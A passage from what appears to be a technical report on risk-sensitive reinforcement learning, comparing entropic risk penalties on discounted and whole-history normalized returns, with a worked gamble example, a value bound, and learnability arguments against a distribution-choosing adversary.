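A fixed, undiscounted penalty on whole histories fits the definition of learnability directly, because the hypothesis doesn't change with γ. The value of a policy is then the entropic value of its normalized return, −(1/β) log E_P[exp(−βU_γ)]. Since U_γ lies between 0 and 1, the adversary can change the relative odds of two histories by at most a factor of exp(β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1.

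This objective is equivalent to applying entropic risk with parameter β(1−γ) to the ordinary discounted sum. At time t, the agent's risk aversion is β(1−γ)γᵗ, so it starts low when the horizon is long and falls further over time.

Pitera and Stettner separate two limits that this objective combines. In the first, the risk parameter stays fixed while γ tends to 1. For any given date, once γ is close enough to 1, the agent's rule for that date would be optimal for the average-reward entropic problem if used forever. In the second, γ stays fixed while risk aversion tends to 0. Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control*, prove that some optimal policy becomes stationary after finitely many steps. From then on, the agent can follow a rule that is also optimal for a risk-neutral agent.

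The two limits can recommend different actions. Pitera and Stettner's example uses the gambles from Jaquette's example, here before discounting. Every second step, the agent chooses between f, which later pays 0 or 8 with equal probability, and g, which pays 1 immediately and later pays 8 with probability 0.1. Ignoring a small probability of other moves, a calculation made for this report gives the number of cycles in which the agent chooses g before switching to f for good:

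| Risk parameter for the discounted sum | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | 3 cycles | 28 cycles |
| Fixed penalty on the normalized return, 10(1−γ) | 3 cycles | 0 cycles |

With the parameter fixed at 1, the agent stays cautious longer as γ rises, which agrees with the first limit. With a fixed penalty on the normalized return instead, the longer-lived agent behaves like a risk-neutral one from the start.

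A bound derived for this report shows how quickly this penalty loses its effect. Under the ordinary optimal policy, each random transition changes the expected normalized return by an amount with a range of at most (1−γ)γ^(t+1)D, where D is again the spread of the ordinary optimal values. Applying Hoeffding's lemma at every step shows that the penalty lowers the optimal value by at most

βD²(1−γ)/16.

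For β = 10, D = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 0.006, and the actual reduction for the risky arm is about 0.002. As the horizon grows, the penalized value approaches the ordinary expectation if long-run averages converge to a single number. Otherwise the normalized return remains random, and the penalty keeps the value below the expectation. In the draw for life, the value is 0.686 at every horizon.

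The same property makes it harder for the adversary to deceive a learner. In the two-arm counterexample, the adversary makes a good arm look bad, at a penalty of 1.758/β per play. With a fixed β and a discounted penalty, each play adds at most 1.758(1−γ)/β in normalized units. The total penalty for a thousand deceptive plays therefore tends to 0 as γ tends to 1, and the larger of the learner's two regrets stays above about 0.078 when β = 1. With the whole-history penalty, each deceptive play adds 1.758/β, while the adversary can never reduce the agent's utility by more than 1. At β = 10, six such plays add a penalty of about 1.05, which is more than the adversary could gain from them.

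This makes the two hypotheses learnable, by another argument worked out for this report. Suppose the learner tries the risky arm about 1/√(1−γ) times, then commits to whichever arm looks better. As γ approaches 1, the share of the discounted horizon spent exploring tends to zero. The nominal probability δ of committing to the wrong arm also tends to zero, and the possibility of this mistake lowers the entropic value of the normalized return by at most δ(exp(β) − 1)/β. The regret on both hypotheses therefore tends to zero. Making β proportional to 1−γ in the discounted penalty has the same effect, because the penalty for each early deception then no longer shrinks as the horizon grows.

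The tradeoff is a weaker form of robustness. In the limit, the hypothesis that the risky arm wins with probability 0.9 gives that arm a value of 0.9, as if there were no adversary. But the penalty keeps its effect on irreversible risks. A class of hypotheses with such risks can also be learnable if the agent doesn't have to discover the risks by experience. For instance, the hypotheses might all agree on the odds of the draw for life but disagree about which arm is better afterwards.
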